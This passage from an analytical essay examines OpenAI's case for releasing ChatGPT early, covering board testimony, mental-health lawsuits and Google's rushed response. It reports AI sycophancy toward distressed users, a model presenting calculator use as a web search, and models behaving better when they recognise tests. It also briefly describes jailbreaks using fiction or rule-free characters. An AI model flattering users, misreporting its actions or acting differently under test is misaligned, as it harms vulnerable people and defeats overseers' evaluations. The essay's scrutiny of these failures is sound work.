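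Toner repeated her account under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury saw her recorded testimony in May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, reporting from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, wrote that she found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. She took it as a sign that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, reported that she first heard when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. The two versions differ on how she first found out, but in neither did Altman tell her.

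Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. Tasha McCauley, a third director, testified that Altman wasn't forthcoming enough for the board to do its job. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the launch among the things he failed to disclose.

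None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner had voted to fire Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Still, they agree on a point that one email to the board would have disproved. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so we can't infer from the verdict who knew about ChatGPT.

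Altman may have had a fairly innocent reason for not telling the board. He may have seen ChatGPT as a new interface on a model that developers could already pay for, and chief executives don't notify the board of every minor release. Zilis was speaking with hindsight when she called it "that whole massive thing". But if so, OpenAI's leaders didn't regard the launch as an important step in preparing society for AI. If they had, they would presumably have mentioned it to the board, which was responsible for the company's mission.

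Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't even notice the launch, according to the report that Willison quotes. OpenAI still did some safety work before the launch. Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, played a crucial part in refining how ChatGPT conversed, and the team spent two weeks red teaming it. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner testified that the board's procedures became "less slapdash" over time (Local News Matters, 2026).

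### Did the argument come before the decision?

OpenAI was already making the core of its learning argument by the time it launched ChatGPT. It had defended GPT-2's staged release in similar terms in 2019, published its lessons from GPT-3 in March 2022, and used the phrase "iterative deployment" on launch day. The fullest statement of the argument, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, came about twelve weeks after the launch, when ChatGPT was famous and OpenAI had much more to defend.

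OpenAI may have sincerely believed in iterative deployment and still launched ChatGPT when it did for other reasons. Releasing GPT-3.5 before GPT-4 fits iterative deployment because it makes the step smaller, but a company trying to beat a rival to market would do the same, so we can't infer the reason from the choice of model. OpenAI's other choices are harder to explain by a wish to learn from real use. If that had been its main reason, shelving the chatbot in the autumn would have been odd. Learning from use didn't require a two-week deadline either, and OpenAI's own list of safety methods from that March included starting with a small user base.

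Most likely, the argument made an early release seem right to Altman and Schulman, and competition determined when it happened. That doesn't refute the argument, because most of its six premises are claims about the world, not about Altman's motives. But premise 6 relies on the developer to change course when release becomes too dangerous. If a rumour about a rival could lead OpenAI to launch sooner despite staff doubts when the stakes were low, it's hard to be confident that the company would hold back when the stakes were high.

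The adaptation argument is the weakest explanation for the decision. OpenAI expected only a small crowd to try ChatGPT, so it could not have planned for hundreds of millions of people to adapt to it. Hardly any head teachers or ministers would have come across a website with 50,000 users. At most, OpenAI might have hoped that a small release would start a conversation among people who already followed AI.

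The adaptation argument might justify keeping ChatGPT open once large numbers of people were using it. OpenAI made that choice knowingly and repeatedly. It later aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Information (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was about to reach that target, some seven months late.

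## What did OpenAI learn from people's use of ChatGPT?

Premise 2 is that real use shows developers faults that testing misses. OpenAI has certainly found faults through four years of real use, but that isn't quite enough to support the premise, because its testers may already have known about a fault, or a trial with a few thousand volunteers might have found it just as well. How long users had to live with a fault before OpenAI fixed it also matters.

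### Getting round the refusals

Users soon discovered how easily they could get around ChatGPT's refusals, and within days of the launch they were sharing tricks on social media. If ChatGPT refused a request, they would ask for the same thing as a piece of fiction, or tell the chatbot to play a character who had no rules. OpenAI could block a particular wording fairly quickly, but users then found another, and the general weakness remained after many rounds of fixes.

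OpenAI knew at launch that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions, and warned of this in its announcement, but it didn't have a full list of the tricks people could use to make that happen. A few thousand motivated testers would probably have found most of the early tricks, because each took only one inventive person typing prompts. A small trial would have been less useful later, when OpenAI was trying to keep up with a large crowd that kept inventing new ones.

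### Deliberate misuse

OpenAI has reported regularly on malicious use since February 2024, when it and Microsoft described closing accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The hackers were mostly using the models for routine tasks, such as translating documents and fixing bugs in their code, although people had feared that language models would give them new powers. That May, OpenAI described five covert propaganda campaigns and judged that its models hadn't meaningfully increased their audiences, despite fears that propagandists would flood the internet with persuasive text. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks, and it still thought they were mainly using AI to do familiar things faster.

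These reports cover only the people OpenAI caught, and they describe what the models of the time could do. Still, this is probably the best example of a lesson that required a public release, because no company could recruit North Korean hackers for a trial. But the release that let OpenAI study how hackers used ChatGPT also gave them access to it.

OpenAI's attention to malicious users also left a gap in its monitoring. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI could therefore miss these problems even with hundreds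 of millions of conversations on its servers. It had made much the same mistake with GPT-3.

### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and a Harvard economist, gives the fullest account of ordinary use. It draws on a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed identifying details and language models sorted the messages by topic, so no member of the research team saw what users had written, according to Harvard. The sample covered only consumer accounts, not company subscriptions.

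Three topics made up nearly 80% of conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, lists practical guidance at 28.3%, writing at 28.1% and seeking information at 21.3%. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that information-seeking grew especially fast, from 14% to 24%, and that tutoring made up about a tenth of all messages. Programming was a relatively small use. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70%.

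OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides messages by purpose. About 49% were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "doing" (requesting a piece of work, such as a draft), and 11% were "expressing" (personal reflection and play).

A small trial in 2022 would have been a poor guide to how the public uses ChatGPT, because the early users were unusual. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024, compared with 52% in July 2025. A company more or less has to release a chatbot to the general public to learn how they will use it. Most of what OpenAI learned this way is market research, and it matters for safety mainly because people who ask for advice are more exposed to bad advice than people who ask for a cover letter.

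The people most at risk are also easy to miss in averages. Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression was a relatively small share of use, which is reassuring about the typical user, but a small share of several hundred million people is still a lot of people.

### Emotional use

OpenAI had reason to worry about emotional dependence before it released ChatGPT. In 2020, one of GPT-3's customers was Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger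 later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

OpenAI didn't study the subject systematically until autumn 2024, after it had given ChatGPT a more human-sounding voice. Early testers had told the voice "I'll miss you" when they finished. OpenAI then worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies, which they published in spring 2025.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automatic classifiers, prompts that have a language model check a conversation for signs such as loneliness, pet names or requests for emotional support. They ran these on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. They paid particular attention to about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature. Even among these, most almost never set off a given classifier, but in the top tenth, a small number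 did so in more than half of their conversations.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomised trial, in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people.

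The trial can't show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers randomised the version and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked more. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season could have been the cause. The comparison between versions is more reliable. For the same amount of use, people with either voice did somewhat better than people with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

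OpenAI could have learned that heavy use is linked to dependence without a public release. It found the link in a trial of fewer than a thousand consenting volunteers, who received $100 each, and it could have run much the same trial in 2022. But OpenAI could learn little about extreme cases from the trial, because participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged about 28. Some of the people who later lost touch with reality were talking to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

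### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented lesson is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users rather than tell them what is true or good for them. ChatGPT's default model in early 2025 was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how one of these updates went wrong.

InstructGPT used a single reward model, but OpenAI now combines several reward signals, which score answers on things such as correctness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

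A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

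The new version, which staff called HH, did well on OpenAI's automatic tests. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back each day.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Perhaps the concern never reached a formal report. Either way, OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease.

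The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

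OpenAI's first explanation, posted on 29 April and reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. It also said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work. OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment.

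Real users found in two days what OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI fixed it in about five. Learning by release seems to have worked well here, but I don't think the episode supports premise 2 nearly as strongly as it appears to.

OpenAI's own experts had noticed something was wrong before the launch. OpenAI could also have tested properly for sycophancy, since its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The fault came partly from real use, because OpenAI had trained the model on users' approval and then took that approval as evidence that the training had worked.

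OpenAI did run a small trial, the A/B test, but the results were misleading because OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers rather than whether they were good. A small trial with better questions might well have caught the problem. OpenAI seems to agree, since one of its remedies was an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some new versions and comment on them before launch.

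The five-day fix was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, but Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The public had quickly noticed the absurd flattery of the withdrawn version, but GG's milder sycophancy lasted for months.

In an interview with Goldman (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler gave a reason to expect this. He said that training a model not to flatter people might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Other companies haven't solved the problem either. Willison quotes figures Anthropic published in 2026, which show that its model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about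 spirituality.

### How many users were in distress

In March 2025, before the HH update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began getting strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these emails alerted the company to the behaviour. Some users suffered serious harm that spring and summer, and several families later sued.

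OpenAI published its first estimates of the scale that October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), giving them as percentages of weekly ChatGPT users. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
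| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding these numbers together would count some people more than once, because some show more than one sign. Small detection errors could also change the numbers a lot. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false cases, which is most of the number in the first row. The system will have missed some real cases too. The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT made worse, since many people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts without ever talking to a chatbot.

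These figures are still the strongest evidence for learning at scale. At a rate of 0.07%, a trial the size of the MIT one would contain on average 0.7 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so it could easily contain none. OpenAI would have needed about 143,000 participants to expect 100 such people. That's far more than any ordinary trial has, but only about one in 5,600 of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT every week by then. The need to find rare faults is therefore a good reason to have many users, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed that many.

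The repairs took much longer than the HH rollback. GPT-5, released in August, was less validating, but *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI was still working on better tests for emotional distress when the model launched. On 3 October, OpenAI released an update developed with more than 170 clinicians, which it estimated cut unsatisfactory answers in these sensitive areas by 65% to 80%. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% for the August version to 92% for the update.

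OpenAI made these measurements against its own standards, and the clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In 2026, OpenAI still called recognizing such slowly emerging risks a "difficult, long-term challenge."

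OpenAI did learn from people's use of ChatGPT, and users were probably safer as a result. But the October update came about seven months after the first emails, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, and five years after the warnings about Replika. OpenAI didn't add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models until October 2025. That same month, Nick Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could therefore still have a commercial reason to bring back some of the behaviour it had learned was dangerous.

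### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to learn from real use before a release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the method Deployment Simulation. It works like this:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with a model that is already public, from users who allow the company to use their data, and removes identifying details.
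2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discards the old model's reply.
3. The unreleased model writes a new reply.
4. Other models search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds, such as lying about having used a tool.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, it repeats the count on real conversations and checks the forecast.

OpenAI tested a method for forecasting how often a model's replies will contain a given fault after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. If 20 replies in a sample of 100,000 contain the fault, the method forecasts a rate of 20 per 100,000 after release. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is how wrong this one would be if the real rate was 30 per 100,000.

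The best-known result is that the simulation was right 92% of the time about whether a fault would become more or less common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, shows that this means 12 correct predictions out of 13, all for faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused earlier models to fail, got 7 of the 13 right. The simulation's accuracy was 84% when the researchers included kinds of fault that the usual tests don't cover.

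Nobody knows before a release which faults' rates will change a lot. Across all 20 kinds of fault for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI can probably reduce.

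Models can often recognize ordinary tests and may behave better on them as a result, but this method's simulated conversations are harder to tell from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it labeled about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test.

Deployment Simulation supports the learning argument because it relies on real conversations, which OpenAI has from releasing earlier models. Its success is also evidence that ordinary use contains information that hand-written tests lack. But if OpenAI can find a fault by replaying old conversations, it no longer needs to release a new model to find it. This reason for releasing imperfect systems therefore becomes weaker as the simulation improves.

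Useful forecasts may not require a huge number of users. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their chats be published. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data, so volunteers' chats were still fairly informative after two or three years. WildChat depended on OpenAI's models being available, but a company could collect similar data in a large restricted trial.

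The simulation would probably have exposed HH's flattery, which was visible in single replies, if someone had thought to look for it. It is less suited to detecting harm that builds up as a user and a chatbot influence each other over weeks, because it tests one reply at a time. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will do with a model that has substantially new abilities. And OpenAI says the method can't measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that United Nations University reports, a fault at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day. To find rarer faults, OpenAI still has to anticipate them and test for them, or wait for users to run into them.

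## Who bore the cost of learning in public?

Premise 3 is that harm from early faults is limited and reversible. Since August 2025, bereaved families, people who say ChatGPT harmed their mental health, and at least ten US states have sued OpenAI over harm to users and others.

### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family see he was in trouble. They rely partly on strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if the company was careful. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by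 Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school.

Many more private suits followed. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 12 of them into one proceeding, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The motion to group them described eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, says that ChatGPT spent weeks convincing him that he had broken modern cryptography. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

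Some of the people harmed never used ChatGPT. One suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after the chatbot endorsed his suspicions of her. Another concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Not all the cases involve mental illness or violence. In October 2026, parents sued over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for coming off her medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

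On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. Much of the complaint comes from press reports and other people's lawsuits, and Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements.

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states' main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and they also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT as well as money,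 and that some ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI. Texas filed its own suit on 23 October.

The states' motives may be mixed. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had agreed two months earlier to pay $18 billion to settle similar claims about children and social media. The states' cases also test premise 3 only indirectly. Consumer protection law is largely about whether a company told customers the truth, so a state could win by proving that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, even if the chatbot did far more good than harm.

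### What OpenAI disputes, and what courts have decided

OpenAI has admitted general faults but not responsibility for particular deaths. It conceded in 2025 that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its answer to the Raine suit that November, it denied causing Adam Raine's death, said he had broken its terms of use, and said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. In the Florida State case, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech.

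So far the courts have mostly ruled on procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit over the man who killed his mother, but only because the related state case might not settle every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day it learned of the problem. Neither ruling decided whether ChatGPT caused anyone's injury or death.

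It will be hard to prove that ChatGPT caused a user's suicide. A transcript can show that a chatbot said something appalling, but not what the user would have done otherwise. We can also learn very little from the number of deaths. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, some 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 would die by suicide within a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Nobody knows whether it raises or lowers the rate, but a 1% change in either direction would mean about 720 more or fewer deaths.

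### Was the public a test subject?

Critics object that OpenAI experimented on the public without people's consent. The objection has some basis, even if it sounds overblown when the user is an adult who wants help with a cover letter. OpenAI says it releases imperfect systems to find out what goes wrong, which is a large part of what an experiment is for. When it ran a formal experiment with MIT, it used paid volunteers who had consented.

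A company normally has to test a new drug on volunteers before selling it. The volunteers learn the known risks and consent in writing, and usually some get a placebo or an existing treatment instead, so that researchers can measure the drug's effect. ChatGPT's release had no such comparison group, which is one reason its effect on suicide is still unknown after four years.

But drug trials miss some side effects too. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. (As a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of volunteers is the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no cases.) That's why regulators keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale. So they also learn from public use, but only after a trial has ruled out the more common harms.

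OpenAI's defenders can point to products that improved after people bought them. Software companies routinely sell programs with bugs and fix them later. Early carmakers sold cars without seat belts, and the world is presumably better off than if it had waited until cars were safe.

| | Drug in a trial | Ordinary software | Early cars | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death | Lost work or money | Death, including of bystanders | Death, including of bystanders (alleged) |
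| Can the maker undo it? | No | Often | No | It can fix the model but not the injury |
| Consent | Written, after an explanation of the risks | Terms of use | Drivers chose to drive, pedestrians didn't choose anything | Terms of use, none from bystanders |
| Who is paid? | Often the volunteers | The seller | The seller | OpenAI, though many users pay nothing |

The severity and reversibility of the harm matter most here. We tolerate bugs in a word processor because a crash only loses someone an afternoon's work. Regulators require testing before release when software can kill people, as in an aircraft or a pacemaker. ChatGPT is like a word processor for most of its users, but for a few it's closer to an unlicensed therapist or doctor, and OpenAI released the same product to both groups.

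Whether users consented to the risks also matters, and to some extent they did. OpenAI warned in its launch announcement that answers could be wrong or harmful, so an adult who got a bad answer about the French Revolution had little reason to complain. But the warning didn't cover the risk of becoming dependent on a chatbot or picking up delusions from it. The case for consent is weaker still for children. OpenAI says users must be at least 13 and need a parent's permission if they are under 18, but the Florida Attorney General alleges that the free version didn't check users' ages.

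Cars are the best precedent for OpenAI, though an uncomfortable one. American carmakers faced no federal safety standards until the late 1960s, and many people died in crashes they would have survived with seat belts. Courts acted sooner. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker could owe damages to a driver injured when a defective wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. That gave carmakers a financial reason to find defects before their customers did. The private suits against OpenAI could give chatbot makers the same reason, but until they succeed, the people who were hurt bear most of the cost.

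### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's first answer is that the product is useful and most people use it sensibly. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or getting things done, and that they average under 15 minutes a day on it. But here too, the average doesn't show the few who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

Its second answer is that it has added safeguards. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine suit, and in October it released the update on distressed users that it had developed with clinicians. *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company said the latest ChatGPT did more to protect vulnerable children and adults and direct them to help. That August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and more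 parental controls. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company calls its protections for young people "industry-leading" and says that no system can be perfect.

These are real improvements, but even the first came nearly three years after launch. The Florida Attorney General complains that the 2025 controls did nothing unless a family chose to link the child's account to a parent's, and that even then parents got alerts only in limited situations. A parent who doesn't know that a child is in trouble is unlikely to have linked the accounts.

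The third and probably best answer is that withholding a useful tool also hurts people. If a regulator delays an effective drug by a year, some patients die who would have lived, though nobody can identify them and their families don't sue. Similarly, a chatbot might persuade someone to see a doctor in time, or calm someone who has nobody else to talk to late at night. If it does this often enough, it could prevent more deaths than it causes.

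The evidence for this is thin. The Florida Attorney General cites a randomised study in which ordinary people using chatbots, including ChatGPT, misdiagnosed medical problems about as often as people working without one. The Attorney General presents this as proof of danger, but it looks more like evidence that the chatbots made no difference. OpenAI also had options between releasing ChatGPT when it did and withholding it forever. A slower release would have delayed the benefits by some months, and users would have lost much less than that if OpenAI had checked ages or left out the flattery.

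Altman made the general argument in an interview with Politico in October 2026, when he said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". This caused some outrage, and Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, accused him of throwing humanity under the bus. But Altman was explaining how OpenAI differed from Anthropic over regulation. His examples were hacks, scams and misuse, and he said he wouldn't give up AI's benefits for a guarantee of avoiding them all, because people would do "orders of magnitude more" good with AI. He doesn't mention suicidal teenagers in the published excerpts. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, he made an exception for the gravest dangers, such as people losing control of AI, though she had not seen the full interview.

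Read that way, the remark is fairly ordinary, since every society that allows cars accepts some deaths for the sake of mobility. But the people who benefit from AI are often not the ones who get scammed, so it matters whether anyone compensates the victims. Altman had said in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson that he was the person to hold accountable for the rules ChatGPT follows (Fortune, 2025). It would be easier to accept some harm for the sake of progress if OpenAI were offering to pay its share, but in court it denies that it owes anything.

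### Did the harm come from releasing early?

Most of the best-known cases are weak evidence about the November 2022 launch. The Florida Attorney General says that Raine, Brooks and three others in the complaint all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, eighteen months after the launch. OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT when it did and still made different decisions about GPT-4o.

The complaint blames three of those decisions, starting with the decision to shorten testing. It alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a rival Google release, cut months of testing to a week, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". That team looks for catastrophic risks and might not have found risks to lonely teenagers even with more time, so OpenAI needed different tests as well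 as longer ones.

The second is memory, a feature introduced in 2024 and on by default, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. It can usefully remember that a user is vegetarian, but it could also let a delusion carry over from one conversation to the next. The third is engagement. Florida says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and prolong conversations to gain data and subscriptions. OpenAI's use of approval ratings in training, and its later target for daily users, make this plausible, though they don't prove that OpenAI meant to make anyone dependent. The flattering update of April 2025 can't explain Raine's death, because he died about two weeks before it came out.

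So the 2022 launch can be partly excused, but iterative deployment can't, because OpenAI kept using the same argument to justify its later releases. At the TED conference in April 2025, on the day Raine died, Altman said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida claims that he was recommending this instead of guardrails, but the words it quotes don't show that. The bigger problem is that he was still describing the stakes as he had in early 2023, when ChatGPT had far fewer users and no memory of them. If a fault seriously harmed one weekly user in a million, it would probably have hurt nobody among the 50,000 people OpenAI might have expected at launch. By early 2025 ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, and the same fault would have hurt about 400 of them.

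## How did rival companies respond to the launch?

OpenAI's launch may also have changed how other companies built and tested their products. Premise 5 is that release doesn't hasten the arrival of dangerous systems by more than it helps people prepare for them. That premise could fail if one company's release makes its rivals hurry.

Several rivals sped up their releases after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Releasing a chatbot sooner doesn't make anyone less safe if the company has already tested it well, but it's worse if the company skips tests or overrules the people who ran them. The evidence that ChatGPT's launch also weakened safety checks is strong for Google and thin for the other rivals.

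| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red" |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft opens a preview of its Bing chatbot, and Baidu announces Ernie Bot |
| 24 February | Meta offers LLaMA to researchers |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 16 March | Baidu unveils Ernie Bot |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to some users |
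| 4 May | Microsoft drops the waiting list for Bing's chatbot |
| 10 May | Google drops the waiting list for Bard |

### Google's code red

Google already had chatbots when ChatGPT came out. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Communications Today. In August 2022, Google began letting people try a limited version of another chatbot, LaMDA.

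In December Grant and Metz reported in the *Times* that ChatGPT had led Google's managers to declare a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said he hadn't used the phrase himself, but he didn't deny that somebody had (Fortune, 2023).

The executives who review Google's advanced technology met less than two weeks after the launch. A January 2023 *Times* article, reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes a slide presentation that listed more than 20 AI products for the coming year. Through a fast track called the "Green Lane", Google also pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Product teams would do some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

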